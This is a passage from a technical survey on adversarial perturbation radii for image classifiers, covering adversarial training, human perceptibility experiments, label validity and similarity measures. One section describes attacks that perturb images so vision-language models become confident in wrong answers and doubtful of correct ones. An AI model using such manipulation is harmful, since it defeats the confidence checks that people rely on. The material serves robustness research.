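At a radius of 1 level, the attack succeeds on 5.6% of the images that the SIP-AT WideResNet classified correctly before the attack, and on 4.5% for the PGD-trained one. At 8 levels, the rates are 57.6% and 45.7%. The attack succeeds less often on the PGD-trained model at every radius tested, so SIP-AT's lead in accuracy at 1 level comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. Accuracy is the better measure for comparing total errors, while the success rate better shows how much harm an attack adds.

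Dong and colleagues compared 15 attacks on 16 defended or ordinary models and found that the ranking of defences against an attack could change with the radius or with the number of steps or queries the attacker used. They therefore plot a second curve, of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. This curve shows the difference between two models that both end at zero accuracy when one breaks after 10 steps and the other after 100.

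### How the training radius shapes the curve

Adversarial training makes the accuracy curve start lower and fall more slowly. The PGD-trained WideResNet loses about 4 percentage points of accuracy per level over the first two levels and about 5 per level between 4 and 8. The ordinary WideResNet loses 56 points in the first level. The curves cross at a radius below 1 level, so ordinary training is better only if there is no attack or the attack is extremely small.

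One explanation for the lower start is that training at a given radius stops the network from using features that an attacker could reverse within that radius. Redgrave and Czajka define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image.

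Suppose a feature f averages 0.02 for one class (y = 1) and −0.02 for the other (y = −1), and an attacker with radius ε can shift it by up to ε. The worst-case average of y × f is then 0.02 − ε. This is about 0.004 at ε = 4/255 and about −0.011 at ε = 8/255, where the feature indicates the wrong class on average. Training at 8/255 therefore teaches the network to ignore this feature, although it would have helped on clean images and under attacks of up to 5/255. A larger training radius rules out more features of this kind.

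This also explains how curves can cross, since a network that keeps such features does better at small radii and worse at large ones. SIP-AT is designed to keep some of them by protecting part of each image during training.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training depends on more than the radius. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, PGD training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 17 percentage points for the ResNet18 and about 10 for the larger WideResNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step PGD network, trained at 16/255, had a clean accuracy of 60.28%, which is 14 points below the ResNet18 trained at 8/255, though the training schedules differ.

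Clean accuracy also depends on the defense method. Dong and colleagues list three ImageNet models intended for a radius of 16/255, with clean accuracies of 73.5%, 64.3% and 49.0%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary Inception v3. On CIFAR-10, a model trained for certified robustness at 2/255 reached 66.3%, while a PGD-trained model intended for 8/255, which had no certificate, reached 87.3%.

### Scores at the standard radius

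In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from previous bests of 70.69% and 71.07%. The clean accuracy was 93.68%, about the same as Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary WideResNet. Most of the usual loss in clean accuracy can therefore be avoided at this radius, but doing so took a very large WideResNet trained on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one.

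A smaller network, with 79 million parameters compared with an earlier record holder's 267 million, reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues chose its size using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the number of parameters, the number of images and the quality of the synthetic images. They fitted these formulas to many training runs.

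The same formulas predict that accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the training runs they are based on, and they apply only to one dataset and one radius. The limit could be higher at a smaller radius, since true accuracy under attack cannot fall as ε shrinks.

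### Attacks on a model's confidence

The radius also limits attacks that don't aim for a wrong answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images. Systems built on such models often accept an answer only if the model's confidence is high enough. The attacker changed the image within an ell_∞ radius of 8/255 to lower the model's confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones. The answer itself had to stay exactly the same.

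AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For each model on each of three question sets, the median AUROC across seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 without an attack. With the attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all twelve cases, so the models were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

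These figures are for an attacker who knows which answers are correct. An attacker without that knowledge can treat confident answers as correct and the others as wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two confidence measures, and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

Because the balls are nested, enlarging the radius adds images that leave the answer unchanged and removes none. The lowest confidence an attacker can produce for a correct answer therefore cannot rise, and the highest for a wrong answer cannot fall. As a result, the true worst-case AUROC never increases with ε.

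Khanmohammadi and colleagues also varied the radius, using 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. At all four radii, for every model and question set, the attack moved the model's internal state along an independently estimated direction that separates correct from wrong answers. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the conventional value of 8/255, although this check measures only the direction of the effect, not how far AUROC falls at each radius.

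## Whether a bounded perturbation is an unseen one

Robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 counts every error inside the ball, whether or not a person would notice the perturbation. Yet many papers treat the ball as the set of changes that people can't see. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes ell_p norms as the de facto standard for limiting an attacker and, for images, as "a surrogate for human perception".

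Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, put this assumption into a form that an experiment can test. It claims that there is a single p for which every image x has a threshold r(x), such that a typical observer

- sees no difference between x and x′ if ‖x′ − x‖_p < r(x)
- notices a difference if ‖x′ − x‖_p ≥ r(x).

The threshold is the just noticeable difference, a term from experimental psychology for the smallest change an observer can detect. The claim allows a different threshold for each image, while attackers usually apply one radius to all images. If the claim fails for every p, then no single radius for all images can separate seen from unseen changes.

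### Visible changes inside the ball, invisible ones outside it

A norm ball can contain changes that people notice, so a defender spends effort on attacks that a human inspector would catch. It can also leave out changes that people don't notice, so a model can pass a robustness test and still be vulnerable to them.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, found visible perturbations inside an ell_∞ ball of radius 8 levels and unnoticed ones outside it. When they gradually strengthened an FGSM perturbation of a panda photograph, the typical participant noticed it at 4 levels, so the FGSM images between 4 and 8 levels are inside the ball but visible. In a photograph of a cat, they changed only a rectangle of 8×12 pixels in the centre. The typical participant noticed nothing until the change reached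 35 levels, but Inception v3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20 levels upwards. Changes of 20 to 34 levels therefore fool the classifier without being noticed, even though they are outside the ball.

Adjusting ε can't correct both errors. A radius of 3 levels would keep the visible panda images out of the ball, but it would exclude even more of the invisible changes to the cat.

Small movements of the whole image can also take it outside the ball without being noticed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32×32 images that slight shifts and rotations had turned into adversarial examples. Each looked much like its original, but the ell_∞ distance between them was at least 0.87 (the maximum is 1) and the ell_2 distance was at least 15.8 (the maximum is 55.4).

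### Comparing, inspecting and naming

Studies of visibility give people different tasks, and a result from one doesn't carry over to another. In a comparison, people see the original and altered images together, or can switch between them, and say whether they differ. In an inspection, they see one image and judge whether someone has altered it. In a naming task, they say what the image shows.

People have the best chance of finding a perturbation when they can compare the perturbed image with the original, because any difference between the two must be part of it. Someone without the original has to decide whether some graininess comes from an attack or from the camera. Asking people to name what an image shows doesn't test whether they notice the perturbation, since a person can see obvious specks on a digit and still read it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*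 (2015), 203 people who looked at MNIST digits with altered pixels gave the right digit 95% of the time. The digits therefore stayed readable, but this result doesn't show that the alterations were invisible.

### Measuring the just noticeable difference

In their 2019 experiment, Sen and colleagues used three photographs that often appear in this research, a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299×299 pixels. An image of this size has 268,203 colour values. For each photograph, they chose ten directions of change. Two were adversarial perturbations from FGSM and PGD, computed on Inception v3. They designed the other eight to vary in three respects:

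- the number of values changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203)
- the colours affected (red only, or red, green and blue)
- the shape of the changed area (a central box, scattered dots or the area around the animal's eyes)

In the eight designed directions, every changed value moves by the same number of levels, a. Values below 128 go up and the others go down, so no value goes past the end of the range and none needs clipping. If s values change, the perturbation has the norm

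‖δ‖_p = a × s^(1/p).

Each participant began with the unaltered photograph and used the arrow keys to increase or decrease a by one step at a time, going back as far as the original if needed. They submitted the image when they thought it had become just noticeably different, or gave up if they saw no difference at a = 128. Each participant did this for all 30 combinations of photograph and direction.

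Four further trials checked participants' attention. In each, the image stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy, so an attentive person would stop at about that point. Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks.

The table gives the median value of a at which these 42 people noticed some of the changes.

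| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Median a |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | central 8×12 box, all colours | 288 | 35 |
| cat | central 101×101 box, all colours | 30,603 | 12 |
| cat | red at scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| cat | red around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| panda | red at scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| panda | all colours at scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| panda | central 101×101 box, all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
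| panda | whole image, all colours | 268,203 | 9.5 |

### Why no p fits

Each of these changes has an ell_∞ norm of a, but that norm does not predict when people notice them. On the cat, people noticed the small box at a median a of 35 and the large box at 12. The ell_2 and ell_1 norms do not predict this either. On the macaw, the median ell_2 norm of a just noticeable change, measured in levels, was 1,049 for the PGD perturbation and 4,402 for the whole-image change. On the panda, the median ell_1 norm was 8,928 for scattered dots in all colours and 1,068,581 for FGSM.

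These results don't yet rule out other values of p. The two boxes on the cat, for example, would have the same norm at p ≈ 4.36:

35 × 288^(1/4.36) ≈ 12 × 30,603^(1/4.36) ≈ 128.

For any p > 0, the scattered dots and the eye area on the cat have different ell_p norms at the just noticeable difference. Both changes affect 288 values, so their norms are 62 × 288^(1/p) and 37 × 288^(1/p), and the first is 1.68 times the second whatever p is. The ell_0 count is 288 for both changes at every value of a, so it can't explain why people miss a faint change and notice a strong one in the same pixels.

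People probably look at an animal's eyes sooner than at random points in its fur. An ell_p norm can't reflect this, because its value stays the same when the same changes are made to different pixels.

The difference between the dots and the eyes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p-value 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). Sen and colleagues ran nine tests, so they required each p-value to be below about 0.001 instead of the usual 0.01.

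Two comparisons on the panda also show that a perturbation's size under an ell_p norm doesn't determine whether people notice it. People noticed a change to all three colours at 96 scattered pixels when it reached 31 levels, but a change to red alone at 288 pixels only at 57.5 levels, although both affect 288 values. They also noticed a change to a 101×101 box at 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Under any norm with p above 0, changing more values by the same amount can't make a perturbation smaller, so if visibility depended on the norm, the whole-image change would have been at least as easy to notice. The box had an edge, which the whole-image change lacked, and Sen and colleagues suggest that this edge stood out against the black-and-white animal.

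In the panda image, FGSM and the whole-image change both alter nearly every value by the same number of levels, so at equal strength they have nearly equal norms for every p. FGSM adds fine noise, while the whole-image change moves each value towards the middle of the range, which slightly lowers the contrast. The typical participant noticed FGSM at 4 levels and the whole-image change at 9.5, so at an ell_∞ radius of 8 levels they would see the FGSM noise but not the whole-image change.

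### Why p = 3 still came closest

A norm can be a useful approximation even if it is wrong in detail. To find the best one, Sen and colleagues took the images that participants had submitted as just noticeably different and divided the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the photograph. A perfect measure would give the same ratio for every just noticeable perturbation of a photograph. They looked for the p that gave the ratios the smallest standard deviation, leaving out the trials in which people gave up, and found p = 3.

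The two boxes on the cat suggest why an intermediate p does better than the usual ones. The large box changes 106 times as many values as the small one, so if people judged by the ell_1 norm, they would notice the large box at a strength 106 times lower. The predicted factor is 10.3 for ell_2, 4.7 for ell_3 and 1 for ell_∞. The measured factor was 2.9. Spreading a change over more pixels makes it easier to see, but by much less than ell_1 or ell_2 predicts, while ell_∞ predicts no effect.

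Sen and colleagues used a stricter test in 2020. For each photograph, they found the median distance at which people noticed a change in each of ten directions, then divided the largest median by the smallest. A distance measure that matched human perception perfectly would give a ratio of 1.

| Photograph | ell_1 | ell_2 | ell_3 | ell_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
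| macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

The ell_3 norm is best for the macaw and the cat, and ell_∞ for the panda. Even in the best case, the just noticeable change was 11 times as large in one direction as in another. These ratios leave out people who gave up, as about half did when only a single value changed, so the true ratios are probably larger.

The experiment used only three photographs, and changes were easy to notice because participants knew that every trial contained one, controlled its strength and could return to the original. Someone who saw only the altered image would probably have a higher threshold. But the claim under test covers every image, so one reliable counterexample refutes it.

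### Close in norm, different in content

A year before that experiment, Sharif and colleagues found that people can misread an image that lies within a norm bound. They showed separate groups of people original images, adversarial examples meant to fool only a neural network, and altered images meant to mislead people as well. Each person chose one of ten labels for each image. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

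| Images and limit | Original | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ell_2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ell_∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited images by hand until they looked like other digits. For CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues used the same kind of gradient attack to make two sets of altered images, steering one towards high structural similarity with the original and the other towards low similarity. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images. Two perturbations of the same norm could therefore leave an image readable or make it hard to recognise.

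The preprint counts 399 participants, which matches the sum of its three studies, while the published abstract gives 299.

These limits are much larger than the conventional radii. An ell_∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, and an ell_2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people within smaller limits. Their results refute the general claim that a small norm guarantees a similar appearance, but they don't show that images within 8/255 of each other look different.

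### What people see at 8/255

Two studies measured how often people detect perturbations at a radius of 8/255, with different results.

Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each, one at a time. The participants detected perturbations of 4/255 more often than not and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images perturbed by 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

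Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied perturbations that protect photographs of faces from being used to train an image generator. They showed 26 volunteers the original and protected photographs side by side and asked which one was perturbed, with the option to answer that the two were the same. The volunteers chose correctly 35% of the time at a radius of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255, with 30 pairs at each radius.

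| Study | Task | Trials with a perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | inspect one image | 40 of 50 | over half | over 80% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | compare two images | all pairs | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images that people also call perturbed. Suppose one group flags 80% of perturbed images and 60% of clean ones, while another flags 60% and 20%. The second group distinguishes the two kinds better, although its detection rate is lower. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the detection position. It is about 0.6 for the first group and 1.1 for the second.

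The mix of images in the bird study could have encouraged false alarms. Each survey contained ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed, so a person who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right in 80% of trials. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but don't discuss it or correct the detection rates for it.

In the study of faces, Xu and colleagues describe 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers, but someone who sees no difference should answer "the same". They describe no identical pairs, so that answer was always wrong. A score of 35% could come from random guessing, or from people who saw the perturbation in about a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest.

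At 8/255, 60.8% of the volunteers' answers were correct. A volunteer who couldn't see the perturbation and always guessed one of the two images would be right half the time. If the 780 answers were independent, the result would be about six standard errors above chance. They aren't fully independent, since each volunteer gave 30 of them, but the gap is large enough to show that people could see some of the perturbations.

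Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean image beside one perturbed at 8/255, the strongest level in the test, and then a second pair at 1/255. Participants therefore knew what kind of pattern to look for. Because each photograph appeared in five versions, they could also compare each version with others they remembered.

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) gave people much less useful guidance. Its example had a strength of 50, while the test images had strengths of 10 to 18 in the same units. Eleven people judged each face, and the majority answer was right for 47% of images at a strength of 10, 64% at 16 and 61% at 18. Each percentage comes from only 100 images.

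*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) asked 36 people to rate 31 pairs of images as similar (1), different but not annoying (2) or annoyingly different (3). The average rating was below 2 at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and above 2.5 at 16 and 32. The average would also be just below 2 if nearly everyone noticed the difference and nobody minded it, so the result at 8 levels doesn't show that the perturbation was invisible.

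**Image size and display.** The bird photographs were 224×224 pixels, while the faces were high-resolution. When a browser enlarges a small image, its noise becomes coarser than that of a large image shown at full size, and coarse noise is easier to see. Screen brightness and viewing distance also matter, and online studies rarely control them. Sharif and colleagues showed their thumbnails at three sizes for this reason.

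Redgrave and Czajka attacked bird classifiers, and Xu and colleagues attacked an image generator. The resulting patterns need not look alike. In the panda experiment, two patterns with the same ell_∞ norm differed in visibility by more than a factor of two.

These differences could explain why people detected over 80% of the perturbations at 8/255 in one study and 60.8% in the other. Perturbations of that size aren't always invisible, since people could identify some of the perturbed faces when they had the original beside them. But the high detection rate comes from people who had just seen examples and knew that many of the images were perturbed, so it doesn't show that an inspector would usually catch such an image. In each study that tested both radii, perturbations were easier to see at 16/255 than at 8/255.

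*How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a study design that would make such results easier to compare, although it is for attacks without a norm bound. Participants must first pass a colour blindness test, because these attacks often change colours, and people who can't see the changes would make an attack look less visible than it is. They must also pass a comprehension check and a practice round, and the main part includes six attention checks. The design requires at least 600 people for each combination of attack and victim model, compared with 26 volunteers in the study of faces.

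### How papers word the claim

Papers often call perturbations imperceptible without testing them on people. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used ell_p norms in attacks. About 20% of these assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and half used it because other papers did. The rest gave no justification.

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin called the infinity norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because how large a perturbation looks to a person also depends on how many pixels change. They considered this a technical point of little practical importance. It matters more when a paper claims that people can't see an attack. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that attacks are imperceptible, because attacks that must work reliably against robust networks leave visible artefacts.

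Xu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, having chosen a radius of 4/255 for this purpose and tested the claim on volunteers. They note that earlier work on protecting images used radii of up to 32/255, at which people can easily see the perturbations. Their data show only that volunteers who compared pairs of faces did about as well at 4/255 as random guessing, which is a narrower claim than "imperceptible".

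Kamal and colleagues defined imperceptibility by a vote of six election security experts, who accepted an ell_∞ radius of 16/255 for printed images of ballot bubbles. At the same radius, volunteers in the study of faces identified the perturbed photograph in 88.3% of pairs. The two results are compatible because a small greyscale bubble on paper looks very different from a high-resolution face on a screen. The six experts' vote applies to ballot bubbles printed by that process, and doesn't show that perturbations of radius 16/255 are invisible elsewhere.

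### Texture and colour

Part of the mismatch between norms and vision comes from masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. A change of eight levels may show up as grain in a clear sky but disappear in fur or grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by more than that. The ell_p norm depends only on the perturbation δ, so it is the same in both cases. An attacker can therefore make a perturbation less visible without reducing its norm by moving it from smooth areas to textured ones.

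*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* compared a standard multi-step attack with a version designed around human vision. The test used 80 ImageNet photographs, each with one adversarial example from either method, and 35 participants. The attacks took steps of 0.004 with a limit of 1.0. On the 0-to-1 scale, a step is about one 8-bit pixel level and the limit has no effect, so any difference in visibility would come from where the attack changes the image and when it stops.

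An ell_p norm also gives every colour the same weight, although colours differ in how much they affect perceived brightness. On a standard screen, green contributes about 72% of it, red about 21% and blue about 7%. Changing only the red in a grey pixel therefore alters its brightness much less than changing all three colours together by the same amount, though it also adds a slight tint. This may be why participants in the panda experiment noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels at about half the strength they needed to notice changes to only the red of 288 pixels.

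### Just-noticeable-difference maps

One way to account for texture and colour is to give every value in the image its own limit. A just-noticeable-difference map m(x) estimates how much each value can change before people notice, with higher limits in textured areas and lower ones in smooth areas. The allowed perturbations are then those with

|δ_i| ≤ m_i(x) for every i.

This set is a box, like the ell_∞ ball, but with sides of different lengths. An attacker can still project onto it by clipping each value separately, so PGD barely has to change.

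The experiment with the cat reveals a weakness of this approach. The small central box lies inside the large one, and its pixel values move in the same direction in both cases. People noticed the change at 35 levels when only the small box changed, but at 12 levels when the whole large box changed. A map has only one limit for each value. A limit of 35 throughout the large box would allow a change nearly three times as strong as the one people noticed there, while a limit of 12 would exclude changes to the small box that they missed.

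Adding a limit on the total change would help, as in the joint bounds of Shirian and colleagues, which combine an ell_1 limit with a cap on each value. A limit on the total alone doesn't determine how the change looks, because an attacker can make a few bright specks or many faint changes within it. Even a map with a limit on the total can't fully describe vision, because it can't represent the visible edge around a changed area.

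### Measures of similarity

Other measures compare the two images directly. SSIM divides them into small overlapping windows, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in each, and averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical images. It was designed to measure how much quality an image loses when compressed.

In the examples of Sharif and colleagues, SSIM was 0.89 between photographs of two different animals and 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face. Adding uniform noise to the same two originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, although the noisy images still showed the original subjects. The slightly moved CIFAR-10 image of a horse scored only 0.36. Like a norm ball, a limit on SSIM can therefore admit images that show a different subject and exclude images that show the same one.

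SSIM also did worse than the ell_3 norm in the experiments by Sen and colleagues. At the just noticeable difference, the largest value of 1 − SSIM for the cat image was 11,786 times the smallest. Averaging over windows helps explain this spread. A single pixel belongs to at most 49 of the more than 85,000 windows in an image of this size, so even a strong change to it hardly affects the average.

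Sen and colleagues also tested the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of pixel values into another. It gave ratios above 42,000 for all three photographs. When computed from histograms of pixel values, as here, it also ignores where in the image a change occurs.

Another measure uses a neural network. Sen and colleagues passed both images through Inception v3 and took the ell_2 distance between the outputs of its last hidden layer. For the macaw, the median distance at the just noticeable difference was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This gap is unsurprising because they computed the PGD perturbation on the same network. An attack that fools a network has to change its internal features, so a distance based on those features is large even when people barely notice the change.

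LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, is a more refined version of this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Pass both images through a trained image classifier and record the features at several layers.
2. Scale the features at each position to unit length, and subtract those of one image from those of the other.
3. Multiply the difference in each feature by a learned weight and square the result.
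4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

Researchers fit the weights in LPIPS to people's judgements about which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and grows as they become less alike. Because it uses several layers of a neural network, it can respond to edges and textures as well as image content, which no ell_p norm does.

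Sen and colleagues didn't test LPIPS, so their result for Inception v3 doesn't carry over directly. LPIPS still has limits as a replacement for the norm. Judging which of two distortions looks closer to an original is a different task from noticing whether an image has changed at all, so LPIPS doesn't come with a threshold of visibility. The measure is also a neural network, so an attacker can compute its gradient and search for a visible change with a small LPIPS distance. And there is no simple formula for the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance, so an attack has to replace PGD's clipping step with a penalty or a further search. Clipping to an ell_∞ ball takes one operation per value, and the result doesn't depend on a choice of network.

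Combining measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A definition that requires both a small norm and a high SSIM still excludes slightly rotated images, which fail both conditions. If the definition instead accepts images that meet either condition, it still admits every visible change that one of them allows. Sharif and colleagues make this point in general terms and recommend testing similarity on people as well as with a formula.

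## Choosing a radius: unchanged labels and the attacker's need to stay unseen

People can notice a perturbation and still give the image its original label, as they did with the altered MNIST digits that 95% of viewers read correctly. A perturbation inside the norm ball can also change what the image shows. Whether people can see a perturbation is therefore a separate question from whether it is valid, meaning that the altered image x′ still fits the original label.

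Validity matters because robust accuracy compares the model's answer for x′ with y, the label of x. If an attack turns a handwritten 3 into a clear 5, the correct answer, 5, counts as an error and the wrong answer, 3, counts as robust, as the last two rows of the table show.

| People's label for x′ | Model's label for x′ | Result in the test | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | robust | yes |
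| 3 | 5 | error | no |
| 5 | 5 | error | yes |
| 5 | 3 | robust | no |

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the model's answer but not people's, while an invariance-based one does the reverse. An image can also become so unclear that people can't agree on any label, in which case no answer is right.

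### Objects erased and added at 16/255

Qin and colleagues had doubts about a radius of 16/255 on ImageNet after looking at attacked images. They trained a network for this radius with their penalty on non-linearity, then attacked it on a photograph of a bobsled. The attack removed the curb at the side of the picture and added faint objects to the white background.

Accuracy also changed sharply with the radius. Their network had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 4/255, while the three defended networks they tested at 16/255 had only 6.1% to 7.5%. An attack aimed at a randomly chosen label succeeded on at most 0.5% of images at 4/255, but on 38% to 44% at 16/255.

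The bobsled pictures come from several attacks on a single photograph, and Qin and colleagues didn't ask other people to label them. They show that 16/255 is enough to change the content of an image, but not how often people would change its label. Tramèr and colleagues cite another example at the same radius, in which an attack made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class, so the image could reasonably be labeled that way.

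### People's labels for attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often attacks at 8/255 produce invalid images. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, rated their confidence in each label as low or high, and then labelled the clean versions.

On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images they labelled. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that the same researchers' scaling laws predict for models with unlimited computation.

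The attack accounts for only about 6 of the missing 9.54 percentage points. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean images too. The set contained many difficult images, since the model misclassifies about 630 test images before any attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues added a fourth labeller, the AI model GPT-4, to decide which images were invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of those they examined and 7.3% of the test set.

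They call 39% of the invalid images, about 280, deceptive because most of the people who looked at them gave the same wrong label as the model. The benchmark still records an error on these images. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

Removing all 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore understates the model's performance, but invalid images explain only part of the gap between the model and people.

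The human estimate could be too high or too low. Three labellers from one research team are a small sample, and nobody checked the 7,371 images they were assumed to label correctly. The attacks also targeted the model rather than people. An attack designed to mislead people could lower their accuracy further, as Sharif and colleagues found with larger perturbations.

The share of invalid images also depends on the model under attack. Faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one the attacker has to change features that people also use to recognize the object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images computed on a robust network were more likely to mislead people. Invalid images may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve, even if the radius stays the same.

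Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Even so, *SORA* still used the conventional radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2026.

### Digits that change while the model's answer stays the same

Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images on which the model failed, so they couldn't find cases where the model kept its answer even though the label had changed. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases on MNIST, the only dataset with models robust to large perturbations.

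Their automated attack starts from a test digit and finds the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then alters the test digit to resemble that neighbour, within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand with an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

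| ell_∞ radius | Automated attack | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, the ball around some digits contains clear examples of other digits. At 0.4, a person with an image editor could change almost any digit. The upper limit for MNIST is 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image grey, but these results show that labels become unreliable well before that.

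Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified model, one proved to give at least 87% of test digits their original label everywhere within a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits from the automated attack at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when the altered digit should get a different label.

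Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. When the automated attack at 0.3 changed the label people gave a digit, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD examples at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from a small number of digits, but the pattern was the same for every defence tested. Even a network trained at a radius of 0.2 was more vulnerable to these changes than the undefended one.

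The reason is that no single radius suits all changes to an image. For an image x with label y, let

ε\*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people give x + δ a clear label other than y.

If a model predicts y throughout a ball of radius larger than ε\*(x), it is wrong somewhere in that ball. If it predicts y only within a smaller ball, it may still fail on larger perturbations that don't change the true label. In one ImageNet example, a perturbation with an ell_2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should change its prediction only for the first, but a limit on the norm can't exclude one perturbation without excluding the other.

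A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes, so a program could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Why distance between existing images doesn't settle the matter

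A different measurement seems to show that the usual radii are safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) computed the ell_∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances on the 0-to-1 scale. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

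| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Radius ε | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

These figures exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. Every remaining distance between images of different classes is more than twice the radius, so the balls around them don't overlap. For CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images is 54 levels, and the radius is 8.

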